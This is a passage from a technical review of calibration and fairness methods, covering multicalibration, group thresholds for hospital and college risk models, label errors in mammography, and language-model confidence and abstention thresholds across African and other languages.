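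Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen's findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce predictive performance. The choice of base model may explain part of the disagreement. Logistic regression can't represent many interactions between features, so the boosted trees used to recalibrate it have a lot to correct. The benchmark didn't include boosted trees trained from scratch, which might have done just as well.

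Meta's own systems provide stronger evidence on this point. On one platform, 27 models already used boosted trees with Platt scaling. In live tests, replacing Platt scaling with MCGrad significantly improved results for 24 of them, and Meta deployed the new versions.

On a second platform, the researchers compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. Log loss improved for 88.7% of the models, ECE for 86% and AUROC for 80.2%. For the median model, ECE fell by 54% and AUROC rose by 0.17%, so calibration improved much more than ranking. The models had no calibration step before MCGrad was added, so a simpler method might have achieved some of the same calibration gain.

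MCGrad didn't help every model. ECE rose by at least 7.6% in the worst tenth of models, and by at least 26% in the worst tenth of a later comparison of 65 models. The researchers inspected some of the failures and attributed most of those to mistakes in the training and test data, such as drawing the two sets from different populations. They report only overall performance for the live systems, so it isn't clear which groups of users benefited.

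Globus-Harris and Livni Navon provide a general theory for this kind of boosting. If the trees can adjust predictions by group, the average prediction is right in each group. If they can also restrict an adjustment to a range of scores, the predictions are multicalibrated after a final rounding step. Rounding is necessary because calibration is measured among cases with the same score, and without rounding nearly every case could have its own score. The method may not need less data than the original algorithm, because trees flexible enough to make these adjustments need more data to train.

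### Repair without complete labels

A moderation team may have a file of confirmed toxic comments and millions of comments that nobody has checked. Futami and Ishida show how to find miscalibrated cells with such data. For each cell, they estimate

(base rate × share of known positives in the cell) − (share of unlabelled cases in the cell × their average score)

The first term estimates how much of the population is both positive and in the cell, and the second is the model's prediction of the same quantity. Suppose 10% of all comments are toxic, and 30% of the known toxic comments fall into one cell. Toxic comments in that cell make up 3% of all comments. If the cell contains 5% of the unlabelled comments, with an average score of 0.40, the model predicts 2%. The true rate within the cell is 60%, so its scores are 20 points too low on average.

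The calculation depends on knowing the base rate. If only 8% of comments were toxic, the rate in the cell would be 48%, and more than half of the apparent error would disappear. The known positives must also represent all positives, and they may not if moderators mostly check comments that users have reported.

Futami and Ishida tested the method by hiding labels in existing datasets. Repairs that used incomplete labels often reduced multicalibration error, especially for base models that were also trained on incomplete labels, because these had more error to correct. On CelebA photographs and Civil Comments, Platt scaling usually did well on ordinary calibration, and the group-by-group repair was competitive on multicalibration. Scaling with a single temperature was less reliable in some CelebA tests. An operator therefore has reason to try Platt scaling before a more complicated repair.

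### Groups that the repair cannot help

Even the best repair is limited by the available features. In the worked example, 20 of the 50 low-scoring comments are toxic, and all 50 end with a score of 0.34. A larger collection of groups could separate the toxic comments from the rest, but only if some recorded feature distinguishes them. Otherwise, all 50 will keep the same score however long the search continues. Recalibration also can't target a group whose members can't be identified from the features, as may happen with race when nobody has recorded it.

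The method must also be able to represent a group to recalibrate it. A collection of groups limited to combinations of four attributes can miss a group that takes five to define. MCGrad's default trees have at most five branches, although adding many trees together allows more complex patterns. Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad only on yes-or-no predictions, and not on images or text.

Small groups remain difficult to recalibrate even when the features identify them. By default, each branch in MCGrad must contain at least 160 training cases, and the sum of p(1 − p) over the predictions p for those cases must be at least 20. When predictions are near 0.01, that takes about 2,000 cases. These limits keep the trees from fitting noise, but they also prevent a branch from isolating a rare group. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a developer who knows which groups matter should consider collecting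 more data or better features for them, or changing the model.

Multicalibration also treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If past discrimination has lowered a community's wages, its members may really be less likely to repay a loan, and an accurate score will reflect that. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may be justified in such cases. They suggest that an operator could apply a correction such as equalised odds to the multicalibrated score.

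## Hospital models that their users cannot retrain

An operator needs the input features as well as the score to correct cases that share a score. A hospital that buys a risk model may receive only a score for each patient. The vendor chose the training data and the outcome to predict, and the contract usually stops the hospital from changing or inspecting either. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid addiction, recommends adjusting thresholds when a vendor supplies a fixed model, and changing the training data or the training process when the hospital can retrain.

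Hospitals have good reason to check the prediction models they buy. According to *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), one of the most widely used prediction tools in American hospitals is a proprietary model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Outside researchers found that it ranked patients much less accurately than its developer had reported, and that it missed a large fraction of cases at the recommended alert threshold. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) examined four common models that predict readmission within 30 days. They had been available to hospitals for more than a decade, but hardly anyone had evaluated them for bias.

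### Six adjustments to one early-warning system

The most detailed test of a buyer's options comes from a college, where the constraints are the same. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied an early-warning system that predicts at enrolment which students will complete their programme on time, so that advisers can contact the others. Because the researchers couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, they trained a replica of the same general type on 15 years of records from a public college in Ontario, Canada, and then treated it as closed. The replica had an AUROC of 0.86 on 42,138 test students.

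The system can miss a struggling student, who then never appears on an adviser's list, or flag a student who would have succeeded anyway, which takes up an adviser's time and may stigmatise the student. The equivalent errors in a hospital are sending a high-risk patient home without follow-up care and using a nurse's home visits on a low-risk patient.

McConvey and colleagues calibrated the scores of domestic and international students separately. This alone raised the share of struggling students missed from 37% to 44% among domestic students and from 41% to 56% among international students, tripling the gap between the groups. This probably happened because the researchers had added synthetic unsuccessful students to balance the training data, which made the raw scores too pessimistic. Calibration corrected the scores, so the system flagged fewer students with a cut-off near 0.5. An operator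 who recalibrates a purchased score therefore also has to reconsider the cut-off.

The researchers then applied six adjustments to the calibrated scores:

- *Threshold tuning* moves the single cut-off that all groups share, looking for a balance between accuracy and equal rates of predicted success.
- *Group-specific calibration* fits a separate logistic regression to each group's scores.
- *Reject-option relabelling* changes predictions with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Students in the group it treats as disadvantaged become "will succeed", and all others become "at risk".
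- *Prediction flipping* combines the model's confidence with a guess at the student's group, and reverses the predictions that look most biased.
- *Audit-and-correct* trains a substitute model on the college's own data. It estimates how each prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some of the predictions that change most.
- *Quantile thresholds* give each group its own cut-off, placed so that the system predicts success for about half of the group.

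The table shows the results when the groups were domestic and international students.

| Adjustment | Predictions changed | Struggling students missed: domestic | International | Successful students flagged: domestic | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (calibrated scores) | – | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| Threshold tuning | 942 | 49.9% | 56.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Group-specific calibration | 0 | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
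| Reject-option relabelling | 1,141 | 38.4% | 58.2% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Prediction flipping | 76 | 43.8% | 55.1% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Audit-and-correct | 706 | 43.8% | 77.3% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Quantile thresholds | 15,485 | 16.4% | 8.7% | 37.1% | 50.0% |

The scores were already calibrated for each of these two groups, so group-specific calibration had nothing to correct. Threshold tuning brought the groups' rates of predicted success closer together, but it did so by missing more domestic students.

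Reject-option relabelling and audit-and-correct both widened the gap between international and domestic students in how often the model missed those who were struggling. In the researchers' code, both methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. All 706 predictions that audit-and-correct changed were for international students. The published rates imply that about 580 of those students were struggling and were dropped from the advisers' lists.

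McConvey and colleagues reran both methods with the disadvantaged group defined as the one with the lowest rate of predicted success. Audit-and-correct then changed nothing, because its other settings were also set for a minority group. Reject-option relabelling missed 50% of struggling domestic students and 46% of international ones, which is close to equal but worse than before for domestic students. In an early-warning system, a "favourable" prediction also means that the student gets no help, so an operator has to decide which error matters before choosing which group to favour.

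Prediction flipping did the most damage when the groups were defined by gender. The method was meant to give successful women and men the same chance of a correct prediction, and nearly did so by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. The published rates imply that roughly 3,400 of the 4,842 changed predictions removed a struggling student from the list. McConvey and colleagues call this kind of result *fairness theatre*, because the measure on the institution's dashboard improves while students bear more of the errors that matter.

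Quantile thresholds missed by far the fewest struggling students but flagged about half of all students, while advisers could handle perhaps 8 to 25%. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. The workload is this high because of the target the researchers chose. The same method could flag 20% of each group instead, but the study doesn't report how many struggling students it would then miss.

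The results for the smallest group are weak evidence about any method. Only 42 test students had an unknown or non-binary gender, and 18 of them succeeded. Three adjustments raised the share of successful students recognised from 67% to 72%, a difference of one student.

The replica's error rates may not exactly match those of the vendor's model. The study also leaves out the most obvious remedy for unequal misses, setting a separate cut-off for each group so that the model misses the same share of struggling students in each.

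### Separate calibration, then separate thresholds

Roy and colleagues tested this kind of remedy on simulated patients. They generated records for 12,000 patients for each of 16 conditions, including diabetes and sepsis, and did this three times, for 48 runs. The base model, a set of boosted decision trees, didn't receive the patients' insurance status. But the researchers had inflated some of its other inputs for the disadvantaged group without changing those patients' true risk, so its errors still differed by insurance status.

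The first adjustment was group-wise Platt scaling. For a patient in group a with score p, the new score is

p′ = σ(αₐ × logit(p) + βₐ)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and σ is the sigmoid function. The operator fits αₐ and βₐ separately for each group on held-out patients. Roy and colleagues also weighted those patients to make the groups more comparable.

As long as αₐ is positive, a higher old score gives a higher new score within the group, so the order of its patients, and therefore its AUROC, can't change. Two patients from different groups can change order, which is how overall AUROC rose from 0.796 to 0.799.

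The second adjustment kept the recalibrated scores and used a separate cut-off for each group, chosen to minimise the error-rate gap while keeping at least 96% of the original accuracy. The error-rate gap is the largest difference between any two insurance groups in either the true or the false positive rate. The table shows averages over the 48 runs.

| | Original scores | Group-wise Platt scaling | Platt scaling and group thresholds |
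|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate gap | 0.509 | 0.518 | 0.224 |
| Runs in which the gap shrank | – | 19 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| ECE, averaged over groups | 0.064 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Runs in which ECE fell | – | 33 of 48 | 33 of 48 |

Platt scaling usually improved calibration, but it was about as likely to widen the error-rate gap as to narrow it. This is because group-wise Platt scaling indirectly moves each group's cut-off to a point that depends on calibration and has no particular connection with equal error rates. For example, if the formula uses αₐ = 1 and βₐ = 0.8 for one group, an old score of 0.31 becomes 0.50, so a shared cut-off of 0.50 on the new scores is the same as a cut-off of 0.31 on that group's old scores.

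For the same reason, separate cut-offs on the original scores could have selected the same patients, so the Platt step probably contributed little to the smaller gap in the last column. Its benefit is a somewhat more accurate probability for the staff who read it.

The simulation may overstate how well group thresholds work, because inflating a group's inputs mostly shifts its scores in one direction, and separate thresholds can correct that kind of error. Even so, a gap of 22 percentage points remained.

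In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025) used real patient data from NYC Health + Hospitals, a public hospital system, to examine two models in its medical-record system, one for asthma and one for readmission. They found the largest bias by race and ethnicity in the asthma model and by insurance in the readmission model. A successful adjustment had to bring every group's error-rate gap below 5 percentage points, reduce accuracy by less than 10% and change the number of alerts by less than 20%. Group-specific thresholds met all three conditions, but reject-option relabelling didn't. Setting these limits in advance also let Mackin and colleagues rule out a repair like the college's quantile thresholds, which equalises groups by sending staff far too many alerts.

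Roy and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on how staff use the score. In septic shock, each hour's delay in effective treatment after blood pressure drops is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%, so they prioritize equal rates of missed cases across groups. The number of alarms must also stay manageable, because staff who get too many false ones may ignore a real one. When doctors instead use the predicted risk of death itself to discuss goals of care with a family, calibration matters most, because a score that is too high for one group could lead to less treatment for its members.

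A hospital may have too few patients to detect the bias it wants to correct. In the simulation, the gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points but was not statistically significant in any of the 16 conditions. With about 30 positive cases in the smallest age group, a test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more.

Finding the cause is even harder without access to the model. Roy and colleagues tried to identify it by changing suspicious inputs and seeing how the predictions changed. This worked in all 144 controlled cases when they tested the right inputs. When they tested unrelated inputs on 48 biased models, the method detected no material disparity in 36 and attributed the bias in the other 12 to faulty labels. A hospital can't run this test unless it can submit altered records to the vendor's model.

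Thresholds can also go out of date as patients or recording practices change. A monitor that tracked the error-rate gap detected 40 of 48 simulated deteriorations, after an average of about 3,000 more patients had received scores. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, so an alarm level that suits one hospital may not suit another.

### Missed findings on chest X-rays

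Choosing a better threshold can reduce missed diagnoses more than choosing a better training loss. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, compared the two for rare findings on chest X-rays. They trained the same type of network with five losses, including standard training, group DRO and a loss that gives more weight to combinations of finding and patient group that have few training examples.

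At first, they set each finding's cut-off to maximise the F1 score, which balances the share of alerts that are correct against the share of cases found. For rare findings, they then tried the cut-off that found the most cases in the worst-served group while keeping at least 5% of alerts correct. All groups share this cut-off, so the hospital needs group labels only to choose it.

The larger dataset, MIMIC-CXR, had 78,946 test images and 2,889 positive cases across 13 rare findings. The table shows the share of rare findings missed.

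| Patients | Standard training | Group DRO | Group-weighted loss | Group-weighted loss, new cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.9% | 88.8% | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Worst group by sex | 90.8% | 94.5% | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| Worst group by age | 94.9% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Worst group by race | 96.0% | 98.4% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Worst group by insurance | 90.5% | 94.0% | 90.2% | 81.9% |

With the original cut-offs, the overall share of findings missed differed by less than 4 points across the five losses. The new cut-offs reduced that share by 8 to 13 points for every loss, including group DRO, but they helped the average patient more than the worst-served groups. With the group-weighted loss, the gap between the worst racial group and all patients grew from 8 points to 14, and the gaps by sex, age and insurance grew too. Every group had fewer missed findings, so the wider gaps were not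 a result of levelling down.

On the smaller Vietnamese dataset, VinDr-CXR, training mattered as well. The group-weighted loss reduced the share of rare findings missed from 66.5% to 47.1%, and the new cut-offs reduced it to 26.9%. These figures come from only 56 positive cases, with 3 to 19 per finding. About half of the test images lacked usable data on sex and 69% lacked age, which may be why the "worst" sex had a missed rate of only 15.7%, below the overall rate.

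On VinDr-CXR, the new cut-offs also raised alerts for rare findings from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays. Requiring at least 10% of alerts to be correct, instead of 5%, lowered this to 18.2, with 31.3% of findings missed. The trade-off looked better on MIMIC-CXR, where the stricter rule raised alerts only from 6.4 to 7.1 per 100 X-rays and reduced the share of findings missed from 86.6% to 81.1%. Pham and colleagues leave the choice to clinicians, since it depends on how many extra images radiologists can review.

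### Similar ranking, different calibration

A hospital that compares only AUROC between groups can miss an error it could fix. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) audited the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma detection competition. On 10,982 images, its AUROC was 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men, and 0.942 for people under 50 and 0.951 for older people. The researchers found no significant difference between women and men within any age band.

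They then tested calibration without choosing the groups in advance. Auxiliary models used age, sex, the hospital, the location of the mark on the body and the network's internal features to predict where the risk score would be too high or too low. The researchers checked these predictions on patients whose data had not been used to train the auxiliary models. To find which attributes mattered, they shuffled the values of each in turn and measured how much the evidence of miscalibration weakened.

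In the test, the model overestimated risk for some patients and underestimated it for others, and overestimation was the larger problem. Apart from the score itself, age was the attribute most closely linked to both errors. This is compatible with the similar AUROCs, because adding the same amount to the logits of every patient in one age band leaves the ranking within that band unchanged. The competition's leaderboard used AUROC, so entrants had no direct reason to produce accurate probabilities.

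The test allowed no tolerance for small errors, so with thousands of patients it could reject a model whose miscalibration was too slight to affect care. A hospital would still have to measure the error in each age band, and could then correct it by calibrating the bands separately. The audit provides little evidence about dark skin. Skin tone did not stand out as a cause of miscalibration in a second dataset of 603 images, but only 22 images showed the fourth of six skin types and none showed the two darkest.

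Calibrating all patients together can make predictions worse for a minority. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one American hospital and then added 1,000 from another. In some runs they also calibrated the model by isotonic regression, using 200 held-out patients. The table shows the average change in accuracy for the least helpful choice of extra data.

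| Patients | Extra data only | Extra data and calibration |
|---|---|---|
| White | −3.4 points | +1.2 points |
| Black | −4.1 points | −5.9 points |
| Other | −3.4 points | −13.0 points |

White patients were the largest group in 11 of the 12 hospitals, so the calibration map may mostly have reflected their outcomes. The researchers conclude that good data and calibration generally work best together, and that choosing good data matters more. A hospital can't choose the training data for a model it purchased, but it can choose which patients to use for calibration.

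### When the recorded labels are wrong

All these repairs need labelled cases, and the labels may be wrong more often for one group than for another. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such errors in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They trained a network to distinguish dense from less dense breast tissue in mammograms. Radiologists grade density from A to D, and they counted C and D as dense. They then introduced errors into one group at a time by relabelling 30% of its grade C patients as "less dense".

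The researchers grouped the images by which of three manufacturers made the scanner, and a network could tell these groups apart perfectly. For comparison, they also divided the images at random into three equal groups that no network could tell apart. After training, they set a single cut-off for all the images so that 10% of the less dense images in a validation set would be classified as dense. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels that contained the same errors as the training data.

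The table shows the share of truly dense images that the network recognised in the mislabelled group.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No label errors | Errors in training only | Errors in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random group | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

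When the network couldn't identify the mislabelled group, it spread the effect of the errors over all patients. Scores for dense images fell in every group, but a cut-off chosen with correct labels fell with them, so performance barely dropped. When the network could identify a small mislabelled group, it learned the wrong rule for that group alone. The shared cut-off still suited the Hologic majority but was too high for the small group, whose scores had fallen.

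The Hologic result shows how label errors can affect decisions through the threshold. With 30% of Hologic's grade C images relabelled, about 21% of the images recorded as less dense are really dense. Whenever the network correctly gives one of them a high score, it is counted as a false positive in validation. To get the measured false positive rate down to 10%, the operator has to raise the threshold until many of these images fall below it, along with correctly labelled dense images that look the same. The true false positive rate for Hologic fell to 1.2% instead of the intended 10%, and the network recognised barely half of the dense images. The threshold also affected patients whose labels had been correct. Recognition of dense images fell from 94% to 83% for GE and to 84% for Fujifilm.

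A hospital can't correct the labels that a vendor used for training, but it can have experts recheck a sample of its own cases before setting a cut-off. In the Hologic experiment, correct validation labels recovered nearly all the lost performance. They helped the two small groups much less under a shared cut-off. A separate, lower cut-off might help those groups, because their false positive rates had also fallen. Stanley and colleagues didn't test this. They also studied only one rate of error, in one direction, and differences between scanners may not behave like differences between groups of people.

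Rechecking works only if the label records the right thing. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used American model, exposed in 2019, that treated the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model gave them lower scores. A hospital that checked the scores against its billing records could have found them well calibrated for both groups. It would have had to compare the scores with a direct measure of illness to see the error.

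## Language models answering in different languages

When the groups are languages, researchers can give a model the same cases in every group, which they can't do with patients or defendants, because a translated question has the same right answer as the original. Grimbly (2026) used translated questions in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* to test whether a language model's confidence can show an operator which answers to trust in 16 African languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic.

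The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option exam questions per language, translated by professionals from the English benchmark MMLU. Grimbly also used AfriXNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and several smaller checks. Grimbly tested ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the results cover seven of them, each with at least 7 billion. Three models tuned for African languages scored no better than chance even in English, so Grimbly left them out.

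The study compared three sources of confidence:

- *Token probability* is the probability the model gives to the letter of its chosen option.
- *Stated confidence* is a percentage that the model writes next to its answer.
- *Agreement between samples* is the share of ten randomly sampled answers that match the most common one.

### Coverage at the English error rate

Grimbly defines *coverage-to-match-risk* as the largest share of questions a model can answer in another language without exceeding its error rate on the full set of English questions. The model answers only the questions it is most confident about. With token probability as the confidence measure, this share averaged 7.6% for the African languages on AfriMMLU (95% interval 5.1 to 10.4%). Swahili had the highest share, at about 20%.

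| Model | Accuracy: English | Accuracy: African languages | AUROC: English | AUROC: African languages | Coverage at the English error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 55% | 31% | 0.73 | 0.54 | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 33% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 38% | 0.84 | 0.63 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 34% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 39% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 7% |

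Even if a model's confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the model would have to leave many African-language questions unanswered to match its English error rate. Qwen2.5-32B is wrong on 18% of English questions and right on 390 of every 1,000 African-language ones. With a perfect ranking, it could give those 390 right answers and 86 wrong ones before its error rate reached 18%, for a coverage of 48%. In general, the maximum coverage at the English error rate is accuracy in the language divided by accuracy in English.

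This ceiling averages 50.8% across the seven models. Low accuracy therefore lowers coverage from 100% to 50.8%, and poor ranking lowers it further to 7.6%, so each explains about half the shortfall. Coverage in a working system could be lower still, because Grimbly chose each threshold using the correct answers.

Recalibration doesn't raise coverage. Grimbly fitted Platt scaling separately for each model and language on half the questions and tested it on the other half. ECE in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage at the English error rate stayed at 7.5% on the test half, because the fitted map was strictly increasing and so left the ranking unchanged. The recalibrated probabilities are still useful because a user can see from them that a typical answer is more likely to be wrong than right, which wasn't apparent from the original confidence.

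The other two signals were no better. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.56 in the African languages, compared with 0.43 for token probability on the same questions, although the two were equally well calibrated in English. When agreement between samples decided which questions to answer, none of the three models tested could answer any while keeping to the English error rate, even with 40 samples per question.

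### Harder questions or weaker confidence

On AfriMMLU, the AUROC of token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The models' confidence may be less informative in those languages, or the questions may be harder for the models there. Confidence ranks answers to hard questions poorly in English too.

For example, suppose a model answers 100 easy English questions with 0.9 confidence and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard ones with 0.5 confidence and gets 30 right. Its AUROC over all 200 questions is 0.85, only because its confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. Within each half, all the confidences are equal and the AUROC is 0.5. If the model gets 30% right on both halves in another language, always with 0.5 confidence, its AUROC in that language is 0.5. A researcher who matched accuracy by keeping only the hard English questions would find no AUROC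 gap between the languages, even though abstention over the full set of questions works well in English and not at all in the other language.

Grimbly made both kinds of comparison, using two measures of how hard each English question is. The first is the error rate of up to 5,226 other open models, and the second is based on the errors of the other models in the study.

| Comparison | AUROC gap (African minus English), difficulty from 5,226 models | AUROC gap, difficulty from the study's other models |
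|---|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 | −0.216 |
| Hardest English questions only, until accuracy matches | +0.015 | +0.024 |
| The same hard questions in both languages | −0.046 | −0.062 |
| All English questions, weighted towards hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.001 | −0.048 |
| Equal English difficulty | −0.191 | −0.157 |

Matching accuracy almost removes the gap, which shows that African-language confidence is about as informative as English confidence is on English questions that are similarly hard for the models. English confidence may still be more useful across all the questions, because the comparison drops most of those on which it works well.

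For the last row, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten levels of English difficulty and compared the languages within each level. This removes any advantage that confidence scores get from separating easy questions from hard ones, and most of the AUROC gap between languages remains. But questions that are equally hard in English may not be equally hard in Yoruba. On the easiest four levels, accuracy was 46 to 56 percentage points lower in the African languages, and the AUROC gap was largest where the accuracy gap was largest. The remaining AUROC gap could come from harder questions, less informative confidence scores, or both.

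Calibration also depends on the choice of questions. Over all questions, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English. But ECE in the African languages was 0.09 lower than on the hardest English questions, because the models gave many confident wrong answers to those English questions. Grimbly recommends that researchers report a difficulty-adjusted gap with the raw one and name the English questions they used.

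### Larger models and translated questions

The gap widened with model size. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. Confidence ranks answers better as accuracy rises, so the ranking also improved more in English. Higher English accuracy also sets a stricter error limit for the other languages, which is partly why Qwen2.5-32B has lower coverage in the table than Gemma-2-9B.

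Translating the African questions back into English raised accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06 for the eight models below 32 billion parameters. When questions were matched for difficulty in English, translation closed about a quarter of the AUROC gap. Grimbly used a translation model with only 600 million parameters, so a better one might help more.

None of these models is close to the current frontier. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, though not the most accurate, and tended to be underconfident. All the questions were in English, so the results don't show whether the strongest models' stated confidence matches their accuracy in languages such as Yoruba.

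### One threshold for every language

The newer commercial systems tested are *decision models*, which return a probability for each option in a fixed list. A program might use one to sort customer requests and defer the uncertain ones to a person. Three studies from October and November 2026 examined the effects of using the same threshold in every language.

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 requests from MASSIVE, a collection of commands for voice assistants, to systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity in 51 languages. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna recognised a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. At the study's threshold of 0.9, only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer.

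In general, when a system understood a request in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted every language to the same accuracy. ECE did not reveal the gap in gpt-6-luna. It differed from the English value by at most 1.8 points in any language, while coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English. A model can be well calibrated and still have lower coverage in some languages, because good calibration requires lower confidence wherever the model is less accurate.

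Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open decision models, with 26 to 57 billion parameters, in 14 languages and on tasks from exam questions to detecting harmful content. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave 95% accuracy on the accepted English answers. In Tamil, the same threshold gave 90% accuracy, so the share of errors among accepted answers doubled.

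In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) observed both failures when they applied thresholds fitted to English to other languages. On MASSIVE, error rates mostly stayed near the 5% target, but the systems answered fewer requests. On XNLI, the sentence-pair task from which AfriXNLI derives, the systems let through more errors, even in German and French.

| Test | Answered: English | Answered: other language | Errors among answers: English | Errors among answers: other language |
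|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues: MASSIVE, gpt-6-luna | 59% | 27% (Javanese) | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| Šuppa and Kopčan: MASSIVE, Jev | 46.8% | 10.8% (Swahili) | near 5% | at most 6.2% |
| Du and colleagues: mixed tasks, average of 25 models | 85% | 80% (Tamil) | 5% | 10% |
| Šuppa and Kopčan: XNLI, six models | – | – | 2.3–5.1% | 7.8–12.4% (German and French) |

Jev is a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI.

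The effect of a confidence threshold depends on whether confidence falls along with accuracy. If a model becomes less confident in all its answers, fewer pass the threshold, but those that do are still mostly right. If it stays confident in its wrong answers, those answers pass too. Du and colleagues found that accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points on reasoning tasks outside English. When models had to judge what a text implies, accuracy fell by 5.8 points but confidence fell by only 2.2. The kind of task may not fully explain this difference, because MASSIVE contains requests adapted to each language, while XNLI contains directly translated sentences.

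The source of the test questions also affects the result. Du and colleagues compared human translations of the same questions with translations by a language model. The decision models were more accurate on the language model's translations in all 23 comparisons. For Tamil reading comprehension, the accuracy gap to English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 points with the language model's. A company that has a language model translate its English test set could therefore underestimate the gap. Yao and colleagues used requests written by speakers of 16 African languages. The English translations passed the threshold more often than the originals, by 25 to 33 points among requests understood in both versions.

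### A separate error limit for each language

An operator can fit a separate threshold for each language, but this doesn't restore the lost coverage. When Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold to give a 5% error rate, the share of requests the systems answered was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. Du and colleagues had to reduce coverage in Tamil to 60% to restore 95% accuracy, because confidence scores were also worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in Tamil. Fitting a separate temperature for each language lowered their models' ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%, while reusing the English temperature made the models underconfident.

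Translation into English helped more than it had in Grimbly's tests. With a newer language model as translator, the 0.9 threshold affected requests understood in both languages almost equally, with an average gap of 0.8 to 1.4 points. But when every language had a 5% error limit, English coverage was still 7 to 14 points higher, because accuracy was lower and confidence less informative in the other languages, even after translation.

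New thresholds also need labelled data. A threshold that just meets the 5% limit on a sample will exceed it on new cases about half the time. This happened in Yao and colleagues' tests even with 500 labelled requests per language. *Group-conditional risk control* adds a safety margin. For each group, the operator tries a range of thresholds on labelled cases and calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each. The operator then picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most cases while keeping that bound within the permitted error rate.

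If the answered cases contain no errors, the calculation is simple. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the error rate is at most α, the operator needs n answered cases such that

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

It takes 45 answers without a mistake to show, with 90% confidence, that the model's error rate on the questions it answers is below 5%. If the model is rarely confident in a language, this requires many more labelled cases, because only the ones it answers count.

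*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that checks several groups together. The method divides the permitted chance of failure δ among the groups. A question that misses the threshold for its small group can still pass the threshold for a larger group that contains it. The experiments used science exam questions, divided into three levels of difficulty, with a 10% error limit.

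| Model | Answered: one threshold | Errors | Answered: group thresholds | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

With one threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% error limit in 11% of random splits of the data, and in 47% when the test contained extra hard questions. With group thresholds, it never exceeded the limit in 500 random splits, but coverage fell by 37 percentage points. Error rates were far below 10%, which suggests that the method was stricter than necessary. When δ was not divided among the groups, Qwen3-4B answered 58.4% of questions and still never exceeded the limit, though the theoretical guarantee for all groups together no longer held.

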